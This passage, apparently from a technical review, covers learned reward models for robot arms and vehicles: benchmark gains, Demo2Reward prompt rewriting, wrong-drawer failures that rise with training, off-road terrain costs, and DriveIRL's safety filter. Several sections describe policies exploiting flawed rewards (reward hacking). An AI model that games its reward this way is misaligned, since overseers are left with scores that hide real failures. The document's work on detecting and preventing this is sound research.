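| Fine-tuned progress model | 58.9% |
| Original Qwen3-VL, judging completion | 57.6% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| All three fine-tuned models added together | 55.3% |
| Original Qwen3-VL, estimating progress | 54.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |

Even the simulator's own reward added only about five points, so it is hard to tell good reward models from mediocre ones on this test. Wu and colleagues trained one policy per reward and evaluated it five times, and each policy's results typically varied by one to three points. RoboReward 8B's apparent loss is therefore within the noise. Its result is still far below the gains on the WidowX arm, which suggests that a reward model's usefulness depends heavily on the task and the starting policy.

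On 80 simulated rollouts, the progress model's scores matched the simulator more closely for the trained policy than for the starting one. This is evidence against a general loss of accuracy during training, though an overall measure of agreement could miss a single kind of failure that the model scores too highly.

For real robots, Wu and colleagues used the scores to select training data. The starting policy made 60 attempts at each of four tasks. They duplicated high-scoring attempts to give them more weight, trimmed others to end shortly after their highest score, and discarded low-scoring ones. They then trained the policy to imitate what was left. This gives the policy less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model than trial and error does. The table gives success rates over 60 trials.

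| Task | Starting policy | Selected by original Qwen3-VL | Selected by fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe in bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can on cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The fine-tuned model helped on all four tasks. With the original network's scores, successful drawer openings fell from 28 to 11 in 60 attempts, so bad scores can do real harm even when they are used only to select from existing recordings. The same network gave the best result on the tissue task, so testing on that task alone would not have revealed the problem.

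### When the reward rises and success never comes

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) describes a case in which training against a reward model failed completely. A simulated arm had to assemble a nut, and its only reward was Qwen3-VL's yes-or-no verdict on whether the video showed the finished task. The model often output yes too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. The predicted reward rose steadily during training, which on its own would have looked like progress, but the arm did not complete the task in any of five runs.

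Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction and leaves the network unchanged. For the simulated tasks it needs only three demonstrations, in which someone has marked the point where the task is complete. The method cuts each demonstration off at every frame, so a demonstration of 100 frames yields 100 clips, most of which end before the task is finished. A second vision-language model receives a demonstration, the current instruction and some examples of wrong verdicts, and proposes a new wording. The new wording replaces the old one if it does better on this objective:

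share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

On a task where the arm moves a can, the reward model with the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for an objective value of 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749. With the best new instruction, it rejected every unfinished clip and accepted 68.8% of the finished ones, for a value of 1 + 0.007 = 1.007. Losing nearly a third of the true successes to remove all the false positives is sensible because false positives do more harm in training than missed successes.

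Because of the weighting, an instruction that makes the model reject everything has a value of exactly 1, almost as good as the best instruction found. The search rarely recovers once it reaches such an instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it ten times and keep the best result.

On four simulated tasks, including nut assembly, the new instructions raised success by up to 40%. Even with the true reward, success peaked at only 60% to 80% there. RoboReward 8B solved none of the four. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the new instruction did as well as one trained on a hand-written test of success. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

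Some of the new instructions describe the scene wrongly. One calls a blue stick red, and the model's verdicts were more accurate with this wording. Such an instruction is tuned to one network's response to one camera view, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that it may stop working if the visual conditions change after the demonstrations. Like RoboReward's shortened videos, the unfinished clips come from successful demonstrations, so rejecting all of them does not show that the model would reject a dropped lid or the wrong pot.

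### Success and failure rising together

Anyone who checked whether the nut was assembled would have noticed that failure. Luo and colleagues found one that is much easier to miss, because the robot does get better at its task.

In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a *wrong-object failure* when the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out and did not open the middle one far enough. The reward model scored eight frames of video, while the simulator measured the drawers separately. Each training run took 5,040 attempts, after which they evaluated the policy on 512 fixed starting conditions.

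The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points, averaged over three or five runs per reward.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

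Wrong-object failures became more common in every run on a learned reward. Luo and colleagues repeated the main comparison, giving eight runs with Robometer as the reward and eight with the simulator's record. The wrong-object failure rate ended 8.3 points higher for the Robometer policies than for the others (95% interval 5.0 to 11.6). Both groups had the same starting policy, task and algorithm, so the reward caused the difference.

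The Robometer recipe ends an attempt once the model's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer recordings, the estimate passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. Robometer's developers had found the same fault in RoboReward.

Engineers usually make two checks before they trust a reward model. They test whether it separates successes from failures, and they watch whether the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both. In the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But of the 424 failures, 352 were of other kinds, mostly attempts that achieved little, and a success outscored one of those 91.4% of the time. Against the 72 wrong-object failures, it did so only 53.9% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the weighted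 average of the two:

(352 × 0.914 + 72 × 0.539) / 424 = 0.850

So the easy failures dominate the average, and it can look good almost regardless of how the model scores the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues rescored the recordings with different instructions to find the source of the error. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's scores fell almost to zero. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward 8B also scored the middle-drawer attempts higher, but by a smaller margin, with averages of 4.91 and 4.83 on its scale from 1 to 5.

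The behaviour also carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training, in 120 trials per condition. The starting policy succeeded in 10.8% of trials and made wrong-object failures in 8.3%. The Robometer policies succeeded in 17.5% and made wrong-object failures in 24.2%. The policies trained on the simulator's record succeeded in 20.0% and made wrong-object failures in 10.0%. The gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a wide interval of 4.2 to 25.0.

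The policy learned in simulation, so the trials do not directly show what would happen if the arm trained on hardware. The scores suggest that hardware training would go at least as badly, because on video of the starting policy's trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.59 and real successes an average of 0.34.

### Why both outcomes grow

In the drawer experiment, training increased both successes and wrong-object failures, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher. To explain this, Luo and colleagues start from a common form of training that penalises the policy for departing from its starting behaviour. Under the policy that best balances reward against penalty, each rollout's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger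 optimisation. The formula is the maximum entropy model weighted by the policy's starting probabilities.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 20% of attempts, acts on the wrong object in another 20% and achieves little in the remaining 60%. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and β is 0.5.

| Outcome | Score | Share before | exp(score/0.5) | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
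| Success | 0.9 | 20% | 6.05 | 1.210 | 46.4% |
| Wrong object | 0.6 | 20% | 3.32 | 0.664 | 25.5% |
| Other failure | 0.1 | 60% | 1.22 | 0.733 | 28.1% |

The products add up to 2.607, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Success more than doubles. Wrong-object failures also become more common, even though the reward model ranks them well below success, because they too replace low-scoring attempts.

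Luo and colleagues derive from the formula that an outcome becomes more frequent under weak optimisation if its average score is higher than the average over all the starting policy's attempts. The overall average in the example is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so the outcomes scoring 0.9 and 0.6 become more frequent and the outcome scoring 0.1 becomes less frequent. In the drawer experiment, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, both above the overall average of 0.32.

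Stronger optimisation raises the policy's average score. In the example, the share of wrong-object failures stops growing when the average reaches 0.6, at a β just below 0.5, and successes then start to replace them. At a β of 0.1, successes would make up 95% of attempts and wrong-object failures 5%.

A team should not count on this, for two reasons. When the scores are as close as 0.64 and 0.61, even strong optimisation does little to separate the outcomes. Scores also vary among real attempts with the same outcome, so under strong optimisation the highest-scoring attempts matter most. If those are wrong-object failures, they will replace successes.

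This happened in a more restricted experiment, in which the diffusion policy stayed fixed and training only chose among 24 noise sequences. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. DSRL, the method behind the large gains on real arms, also leaves the policy fixed and chooses its noise. So restricting a robot to movements its policy can already produce does not make a flawed reward safe.

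Across 26 settings of this restricted experiment, the formula's predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. The formula is only approximate when training changes the whole policy, because the policy can then learn behaviour that was absent from its starting attempts.

### A test to run before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so engineers can apply it before training. They run the policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. They then compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. One training run took 5,040 attempts, but Luo and colleagues needed only 120 to 512 for this comparison. On a physical robot, a person could label that many videos by hand.

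In a second task used for the same test, an arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the correct one. The scores for wrong stacks therefore had to be compared with the scores for successes alone. When the decoy was almost the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy.

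With the near-red decoy in the favoured position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase, and training raised them from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase with the two cubes swapped, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The same happened in a third arrangement, where the target was in its original position and training mixed near-red and blue decoys. In all, the test was correct in nine studies, and in seven of them the prediction came before training.

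However, engineers need to know the policy to choose the right comparison. In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, well above the 0.34 average for all attempts, so applying the drawer rule there would have raised a false alarm. The test also covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already makes, so it could not give warning of new ways to fail that the robot discovers during training.

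### Scoring the scene with other objects put back

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. Wrong-object failures score highly because the robot moves something the instruction does not name. After each simulated attempt, they return every unnamed object to its starting position, leave the robot and the named object as they are, and render the eight frames again for Robometer to score. If the arm pulled out the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show the upper drawer back where it started and the middle one still shut.

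On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and barely changed the average for successes. The new failure score was below the overall average of 0.27, so the test predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. After training on the re-rendered frames, success at opening the drawer rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's own record. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, the repaired policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

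Two further experiments help explain why the repair works. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced the robot's successes to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by at least 1 mm.

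The repair depends on a simulator that can restore objects to their starting positions and on a list of the objects that matter to the task. The repair can also hide damage. If the coffee robot swept the laptop off the desk to make room for the mug, the re-rendered frames would show the laptop back on the desk, so the reward model could not detect the damage.

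## Field trials outside the laboratory

In a field trial, a robot works on a trail, a public road or a factory floor with its full set of sensors, maps, planners and safeguards. A good result shows that the whole system worked there, but not how much the learned reward contributed. The longest record comes from vehicles, whose developers usually speak of costs. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so too low a cost is the same error as too high a reward.

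### Terrain costs for an all-terrain vehicle

Off-road drivers make judgements that are hard to write down as rules. A boulder stops a vehicle, but grass of the same height does not. In *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019) used IRL to learn such judgements and tested them on recorded scenes. They trained separate cost functions on demonstrations that avoided obstacles below ground level, such as ditches, and on synthetic demonstrations that crossed them. A cost learned this way therefore depends on the vehicle and its driver as well as the ground.

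Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, tested learned terrain costs on a real all-terrain vehicle. They learned the costs from about an hour of human driving. They used laser scans to map an 80-metre square around the vehicle, divided into half-metre cells, each with 12 features such as slope and roughness. A neural network converts the features into a cost for each cell, and a planner looks for a route that has a low total cost and ends near the goal.

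During training, the algorithm takes 7.5 seconds of human driving and has the planner find its own route to the same end point. It then raises the cost of cells the planner crossed more than the person did, and lowers the cost of cells the person crossed more. Cells that neither crossed get no direct correction, although the network still gives them a cost.

Triest and colleagues trained 16 networks in this way and combined their costs using *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), which averages only the worst part of a set of values. Suppose five networks rate two cells:

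| Cell | Costs from the five networks | Mean | Mean of the highest two fifths | Mean of the lowest two fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 9 | 3 | 5.5 | 1 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A planner that uses the mean cost rates the two cells equally. A cautious planner averages the two highest costs and avoids A, while an optimistic one averages the two lowest and prefers A. Caution helps here only because one network gave A a high cost. If all five networks had wrongly given A a cost of 1, all three averages would also be 1.

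The trial took place on a 1.6 km course near Pittsburgh with slopes and tall grass. A safety driver intervened if the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or missed a waypoint by more than four metres. A CVaR setting of 0.9 averages roughly the highest tenth of the costs, 0 averages all of them, and −0.9 averages roughly the lowest tenth.

| Source of the cost | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed | Interventions |
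|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built obstacle map | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s | 7 |
| Learned, CVaR −0.9 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s | 4 |
| Learned, CVaR 0 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s | 3 |
| Learned, CVaR 0.9 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s | 4 |

The rest of the navigation system was identical in all four conditions, so the difference came from either the costs or chance. Chance is hard to rule out because each row covers only about one lap. If two equally good methods needed ten interventions between them, the split would be 7 to 3 or more uneven about a third of the time.

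Greater caution changed the route but did not reduce interventions. At a setting of 0.9, the vehicle went around patches of grass about 25 cm high and drove further in total, while at −0.9 it cut through taller grass. A detour helps only if the avoided ground would have caused trouble, and disagreement among the networks is an imperfect sign of that. Triest and colleagues call how to choose the setting an open problem.

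After each intervention, the safety driver steered the vehicle past the trouble spot so that one obstacle would not count several times. This makes the comparison fairer, but the count measures only how many places required an intervention, not how badly each attempt would have ended without one.

### Traffic cones on a snowy trail

*TravSUITE*, a follow-up paper by Triest, Shaban and colleagues published in October 2026, describes the clearest case of a learned cost failing in the field. It starts from a dataset of about four hours of driving at two sites, recorded in all four seasons. A single network replaces the ensemble and outputs a probability for each of several cost levels in every cell. CVaR is an average over the worst part of that distribution. The network also predicts the parts of the map that the sensors cannot see. The system becomes more cautious when the vehicle is moving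 fast and less cautious when the vehicle is making little progress.

The team drove a snowy course of about 1.4 km with each version.

| Source of the cost | Collisions | Interventions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, without CVaR | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Learned, with CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |
| Hand-designed formula on the predicted map | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Learned by a smaller network, without map prediction | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s |

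The collisions are a subset of the interventions. The operator had instructions to step in when a collision looked imminent, so the vehicle may not have hit something every time. The paper's text also mentions only one collision for the first version.

At one point, the vehicle had to leave the trail to get around traffic cones, which were absent from the training data. Without CVaR, the learned cost was "overly optimistic" and the planned route went through the cones. With CVaR, the cost assigned to the cones was high enough that the vehicle went around them through the grass. The network had therefore given some probability to a high cost, but not enough to raise the average and change the route.

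A hand-written cost would not necessarily have prevented this. The hand-designed formula, whose weights the team had tuned by IRL, also underestimated the cost of the cones, because the predicted map did not clearly distinguish them from nearby vegetation. Over the whole course, the formula needed as few interventions as the learned cost with CVaR, and the vehicle drove faster with the formula.

In tests on recordings, Triest, Shaban and colleagues measured how far planned routes lay from human ones. At the main site, part of which supplied the training data, the learned cost had an error of 1.39, compared with 1.46 for the formula. At the second site, which was absent from training, both had an error of 1.40. The learned cost's small advantage thus disappeared at the new site, where learning a reward is supposed to be most useful.

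Other recent off-road work focuses on longer routes. *Trailblazer* (2025) learns costs from expert driving and overhead terrain data so a vehicle can plan beyond the range of its sensors. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) compares planned routes with 356 human-driven ones and reports an average distance between them of 61.3 metres, against 68.4 for the best alternative. Such comparisons can cover far more ground than a field trial, but they do not show what happens when a vehicle follows a bad route.

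Robots in field trials still depend on human operators to rescue them. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), an all-terrain vehicle drove 250 to 400 metres in each of five scenarios. When it took a dead end or approached dangerous ground, an operator drove it to a point just past the wrong decision. The result includes the time this took, so each rescue at least counts against the vehicle.

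### A learned score behind a safety filter

City traffic leaves less room for error, so Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars, restricted what its learned reward could decide. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe DriveIRL, a planner developed with about 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. They used three fifths of the recordings for training and the rest for validation and testing. They mainly wanted the planner to learn how to follow other traffic, so they removed recordings that contained lane changes. DriveIRL plans in three steps:

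1. A hand-built generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the planned route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. A hand-built safety filter removes those that might end in a collision.
3. A neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest score.

To check a trajectory, the filter calculates what would happen if the car followed it for one second and then braked at 2.5 m/s², while the vehicle ahead braked at 3.5 m/s² from the start. It removes the trajectory if the gap between them would fall below 1.5 metres.

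Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres apart. The one ahead needs 14.3 metres to stop. If the car holds its speed for a second and then brakes, it needs 30 metres, which leaves a gap of 4.3 metres, so the trajectory passes. If it accelerates at 1.5 m/s² for that second, it needs about 37 metres and would hit the other vehicle. The filter removes this trajectory, and it makes no difference how highly the network would have scored it. (The real filter also limits how abruptly the braking can begin, so its distances are a little longer.)

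This limits the harm that a wrong score can do. The car may still follow too closely for comfort or crawl along an empty street, but it won't mount the pavement to get past a queue, because the generator proposes only trajectories that return to the route. The filter relies on the car detecting the vehicle ahead and on that vehicle braking no harder than 3.5 m/s². The generator's own trajectories brake at up to 5 m/s².

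The short list also helps in training. DriveIRL uses the maximum entropy formula and sums over the generator's candidates, which are the same kinds of trajectory the car will later choose from. The sum therefore includes these kinds of trajectory, unlike the sum in the coffee example, which left out trajectory D. DriveIRL can still score a trajectory wrongly in an unfamiliar scene.

But the same safeguards prevent the trial from testing the reward alone. When the car drives well with the filter on, the reward may have scored the trajectories correctly, or the filter may have removed those the reward overrated. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore also tested the car on the Las Vegas Strip with the filter off. It drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator overrode it twice for undesired behaviour, which the paper does not describe. With the filter on, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles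 with no such overrides. All other takeovers in both tests were in regions where the operator was required to take over.

At a rate of two overrides per 8.8 miles, a 6.9-mile drive would have none about a fifth of the time, so the road test alone cannot show that the filter helped. The simulations are better evidence. Over 3,000 test scenarios, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001.

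Hand-written safety rules had influenced the reward during training, so even the drive without the filter was not a pure test of a reward learned from people. For each training scene, the team removed the trajectories that looked unsafe, then labelled the remaining one closest to what the human driver did as correct. When they skipped the removal step in an experiment, the simulated collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

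The operators also had instructions to take over at construction zones and bus stops, and to make way for emergency vehicles. This is sensible on a public road, but it kept the car out of many situations that were rare or absent in its training data, where the reward was most likely to be wrong.

### Better candidates in 2025

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later Motional system, reports that most of the candidates on DriveIRL's short list were unsuitable in most scenes, and sometimes all of them were. In those cases, even a perfect reward could not have led to a good choice. Restricting the candidates had limited the good behaviour available as well as the bad.

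TreeIRL uses tree search to generate candidates, simulating many sequences of braking and accelerating and exploring the promising ones further. The search maximises a hand-written reward that penalises collisions, small gaps, harsh movements and straying from the speed limit. A network trained by IRL on 1,360 hours of human driving then picks the most human-like candidate. If the search finds that the car should slow down, for example, the learned score might determine whether it does so gradually or abruptly.

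Road tests covered more than 500 miles around Las Vegas, versus about 20 for DriveIRL. Tomov and colleagues report that their planner had the best overall balance of safety, progress and comfort among those they compared. This is much stronger evidence that such a system can work in traffic, but it is weaker evidence about the learned reward, because the hand-written reward is now mostly responsible for keeping the car safe.

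Both systems controlled only how the car moved along its lane, and both drove in the same metropolitan area. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, warns that rewards recovered from driving may not transfer to other road layouts or traffic densities. Testing that would require using the same reward in another city without retraining.

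### Espresso, laundry and chocolate boxes

Robot arms have a shorter record outside the laboratory. One of the best-documented cases is π∗0.6, a policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained it to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

The reward comes directly from people, who label each attempt as a success or a failure. Each time step has a reward of −1, a success adds no further penalty, and a failure adds a large one. A learned *value function* predicts the total reward still to come, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. Like the progress labels used by other models, it measures time to completion, but its training data include failed attempts.

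The team uses the value function to judge individual actions. Suppose it predicts 400 remaining steps and then, 50 steps later, 320. The prediction has fallen by 80 in 50 steps, so the robot's *advantage* over that period is +30. If the second prediction were 380, the advantage would be −30. The team sets a threshold for each task so that typically about 40% of the data from new attempts counts as positive. Corrections by a human operator always count as positive. The policy trains on all the data, with each action marked positive or negative, and when the robot is working it is instructed to produce positive actions.

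The value function is under fairly little optimisation pressure because it only sorts actions that the robot or a person has already taken, and the policy does not search for behaviour with a high predicted value. After each round of new attempts, people label the outcomes and the team retrains the value function. Christiano and colleagues recommended the same kind of continuing feedback to prevent reward hacking. The good results therefore don't show that the value function would remain reliable during longer training without new labels.

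On the espresso task and the hardest laundry task, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached about 90% or higher on every task except the hardest laundry task. People judged these outcomes, so the figures do not depend on the value function being right. In another experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a failure unless its collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Practice can evidently remove a specific fault when people label it as a failure. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, by contrast, the reward model had scored the fault highly.

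The robots also worked for long periods in three practical settings. The paper reports 13 hours of continuous espresso making, while Physical Intelligence's own announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, or 18 hours. The robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry over more than two hours in a home that was new to it. It also assembled 59 boxes for packaging chocolates in a factory.

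The factory was a real workplace, but it was familiar because the team had collected training data there, including 360 attempts with human corrections in each round. The new home is a better test of distribution shift, but neither account gives a success rate for it.

No one published a systematic check of the value function's scores. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues plot its output for a few recordings, including a failed attempt in which the value drops when the robot makes a mistake, and conclude that it identifies mistakes correctly. But a few plots cannot show how often the value stays high during a failure, as other models' scores did when the nuts spilled and the lid hit the bowl. The policy improved, which shows that the scores were useful on average in the places where the team collected data.

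Robots that use the company's models have since begun to serve customers. In an early 2026 post by Physical Intelligence, a partner company describes robots that fold laundry in laundromats and homes. The partner measures progress partly by the number of times remote staff intervene. Customers cannot tell from a folded shirt whether the robot needed help, so reliable service does not show that the model is reliable.

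### Tracing an accident to a reward

None of these works reports a public accident traced to a learned reward. This is weak evidence of safety, partly because safety drivers and remote operators are there to stop errors before they become accidents. The cause of an accident would also be hard to establish. If a vehicle hits a cone, the learned cost may have been too low, but the sensors may also have missed the cone, or the planner may have failed to find a way around it. To separate these causes, investigators would need a record of what the vehicle detected and the costs of both its route and the alternatives. Triest, Shaban and colleagues could attribute their system's error at the cones to the learned cost because they had the costs there for each version of the system.

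## Warnings drawn from the reward model's own uncertainty

The all-terrain vehicle went around the traffic cones because its network assigned some probability to a high cost there, even though the average cost was too low. An uncertainty estimate can thus warn of a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed, but only if the model is uncertain where its scores are wrong.

### Noise and ignorance

A reward model can be uncertain because people disagree. One member of the household may want the mug to the left of the laptop and another to the right, and more labels would measure this disagreement more precisely without resolving it. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. A model can also be uncertain because it lacks data, for example if none of its recordings contain a tablet. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, and recordings with tablets would reduce it.

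A reward model can be uncertain because people disagree or because it lacks relevant data, and only the second kind of uncertainty signals distribution shift. People may disagree about where a familiar mug belongs but agree that a robot shouldn't carry coffee over a tablet, even if the model was never trained on such a case. A single prediction can't show which kind of uncertainty is present. If a model predicts a 50% chance that people prefer one rollout to another, people may be evenly split, or the model may have no relevant data.

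*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures ignorance and noise separately. It estimates ignorance from disagreement among several networks that predict future reward, and noise from disagreement among people who rate the same action. The method relies less on an action's score when either is high. It assumes that the measured uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be, which is a strong assumption because several networks can agree on a wrong score.

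### Keeping many candidate rewards

A Bayesian learner keeps a set of candidate rewards and gives each a probability. Bayes' rule updates these probabilities when demonstrations arrive:

P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) × P(w)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature of the scene, and D is the set of demonstrations. P(w) is the prior, the probability of those weights before any demonstration, and P(D | w) can come from the maximum entropy formula. Suppose the demonstrations took place somewhere without mud. Their probability is then the same whatever weight mud has, so the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was before the demonstrations.

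Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied this idea to rewards that engineers write by hand. An engineer writes a reward with certain environments in mind, and it may be wrong elsewhere. They treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, assuming that engineers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they considered:

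P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour)

A larger β means a more skilful engineer. If the engineer considered only dirt, grass and a target, the written reward is equally likely whether the true reward penalises lava or favours it. One way to approximate the calculation is to work out how a robot would behave under the written reward, pretend that β people demonstrated this behaviour, and run maximum entropy IRL on the result.

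The robot's planner must also account for the spread of candidate rewards. Suppose a short route loses 4 points for travel time and crosses three cells of lava, and the candidates weight each lava cell at −5, 0 or +5. The route then scores −19, −4 or +11, with an average of −4, while a detour over dirt scores −8 under all three. A planner that maximises the average score drives through the lava, as it would if it used only the reward that weights lava at 0, whereas one that maximises the worst-case score takes the detour.

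Worst-case planning needs a reference point because rewards are relative. If an action's features are all zero, it scores zero under every candidate reward function and looks safe whether or not it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they set the zero point at the average features of behaviour in training, so that an uncertain robot falls back on familiar conditions.

In simulated tests of the method on small maps, lava covered 5% of the test maps but never appeared in training. When each terrain had a separate indicator, the robot reliably avoided the lava. It also coped with a spurious feature. Two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but in the test some cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

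In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers per cell and had no lava indicator. It still avoided lava fairly well when the written reward used these numbers directly. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target and the written reward used those labels. The behaviour the robot had to match then depended on the 50 numbers only through the labels, which made it harder to find weights that matched it and to estimate their uncertainty.

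A robot that is cautious about everything unfamiliar can also miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as the lava. They suggest using the uncertainty to ask the engineer further questions.

### Mud in a simulated village

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), Ellis, Wigness and colleagues learned a distribution over rewards directly from demonstrations. A person drove a simulated ground robot through part of a village, almost entirely on asphalt, with some grass nearby but no mud. The robot then had to reach three destinations in areas with mud. Asphalt, grass and mud could each have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gave 64 candidate rewards.

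They compared ordinary maximum entropy IRL with two Bayesian versions. One started from a nearly uniform prior, and the other from a prior in which the engineers had encoded preferences among terrains. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Test | Measure | Maximum entropy IRL | Bayesian, uniform prior | Bayesian, informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share of route in mud | 31% | 21% | 6% |
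| 1 | Path length | 327 | 336 | 343 |
| 2 | Share of route in mud | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Path length | 267 | 436 | 431 |
| 3 | Share of route in mud | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Path length | 465 | 455 | 493 |

Both Bayesian versions avoided mud completely in two of the three tests, though in the second their routes were over 60% longer. The ordinary method failed because mud never appeared in the data, so training left its weight at the initial value of zero. Grass, which the demonstrator had avoided, ended with a weight of −0.30, so the robot preferred mud to grass.

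It is less clear that measuring uncertainty explains the Bayesian robots' success. The method calculates the entropy of each weight, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means no information. If the entropy reaches a threshold, the robot uses the lowest possible weight; otherwise it uses the average. The threshold in these tests was 0.99, and with the uniform prior mud's entropy was 0.981, so the rule for uncertain terrain never applied. Mud received its average weight of −0.69, well below asphalt's weight of 1, the highest allowed. With a threshold of 0.95, mud and grass would both have received the lowest weight, −2, even though the robot had data about grass and none about mud.

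The robot also received perfect terrain labels from the simulator, including one for mud. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such a label for any terrain whose weight is unknown. A real camera system that had never seen mud might label it as asphalt, and nothing would then make the planner cautious.

### Disagreement among reward models, and its blind spot

Engineers cannot list every candidate for a reward model with millions of parameters, so they usually train an ensemble and treat disagreement as a sign of ignorance. One can write the score from model i as

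scoreᵢ = true reward + shared error + own errorᵢ

The true reward and the shared error are the same for every model, so the models disagree only because of their individual errors. If the true reward is −5, the shared error is +10, and the individual errors lie between −0.5 and +0.5, all the scores fall between 4.5 and 5.5. This close agreement makes the scores seem reliable, even though people would reject the behaviour. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about groups of models that judge text.

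When several models make the same mistake, a likely cause is that they were trained on the same data. Five models trained on Hwang and colleagues' cubes might all judge by colour, though the five in McKinney and colleagues' grid world made different mistakes from one another.

Choosing another way to combine the scores does not solve the problem. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper on language models, compare the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. All three follow, exactly or approximately, from one formula:

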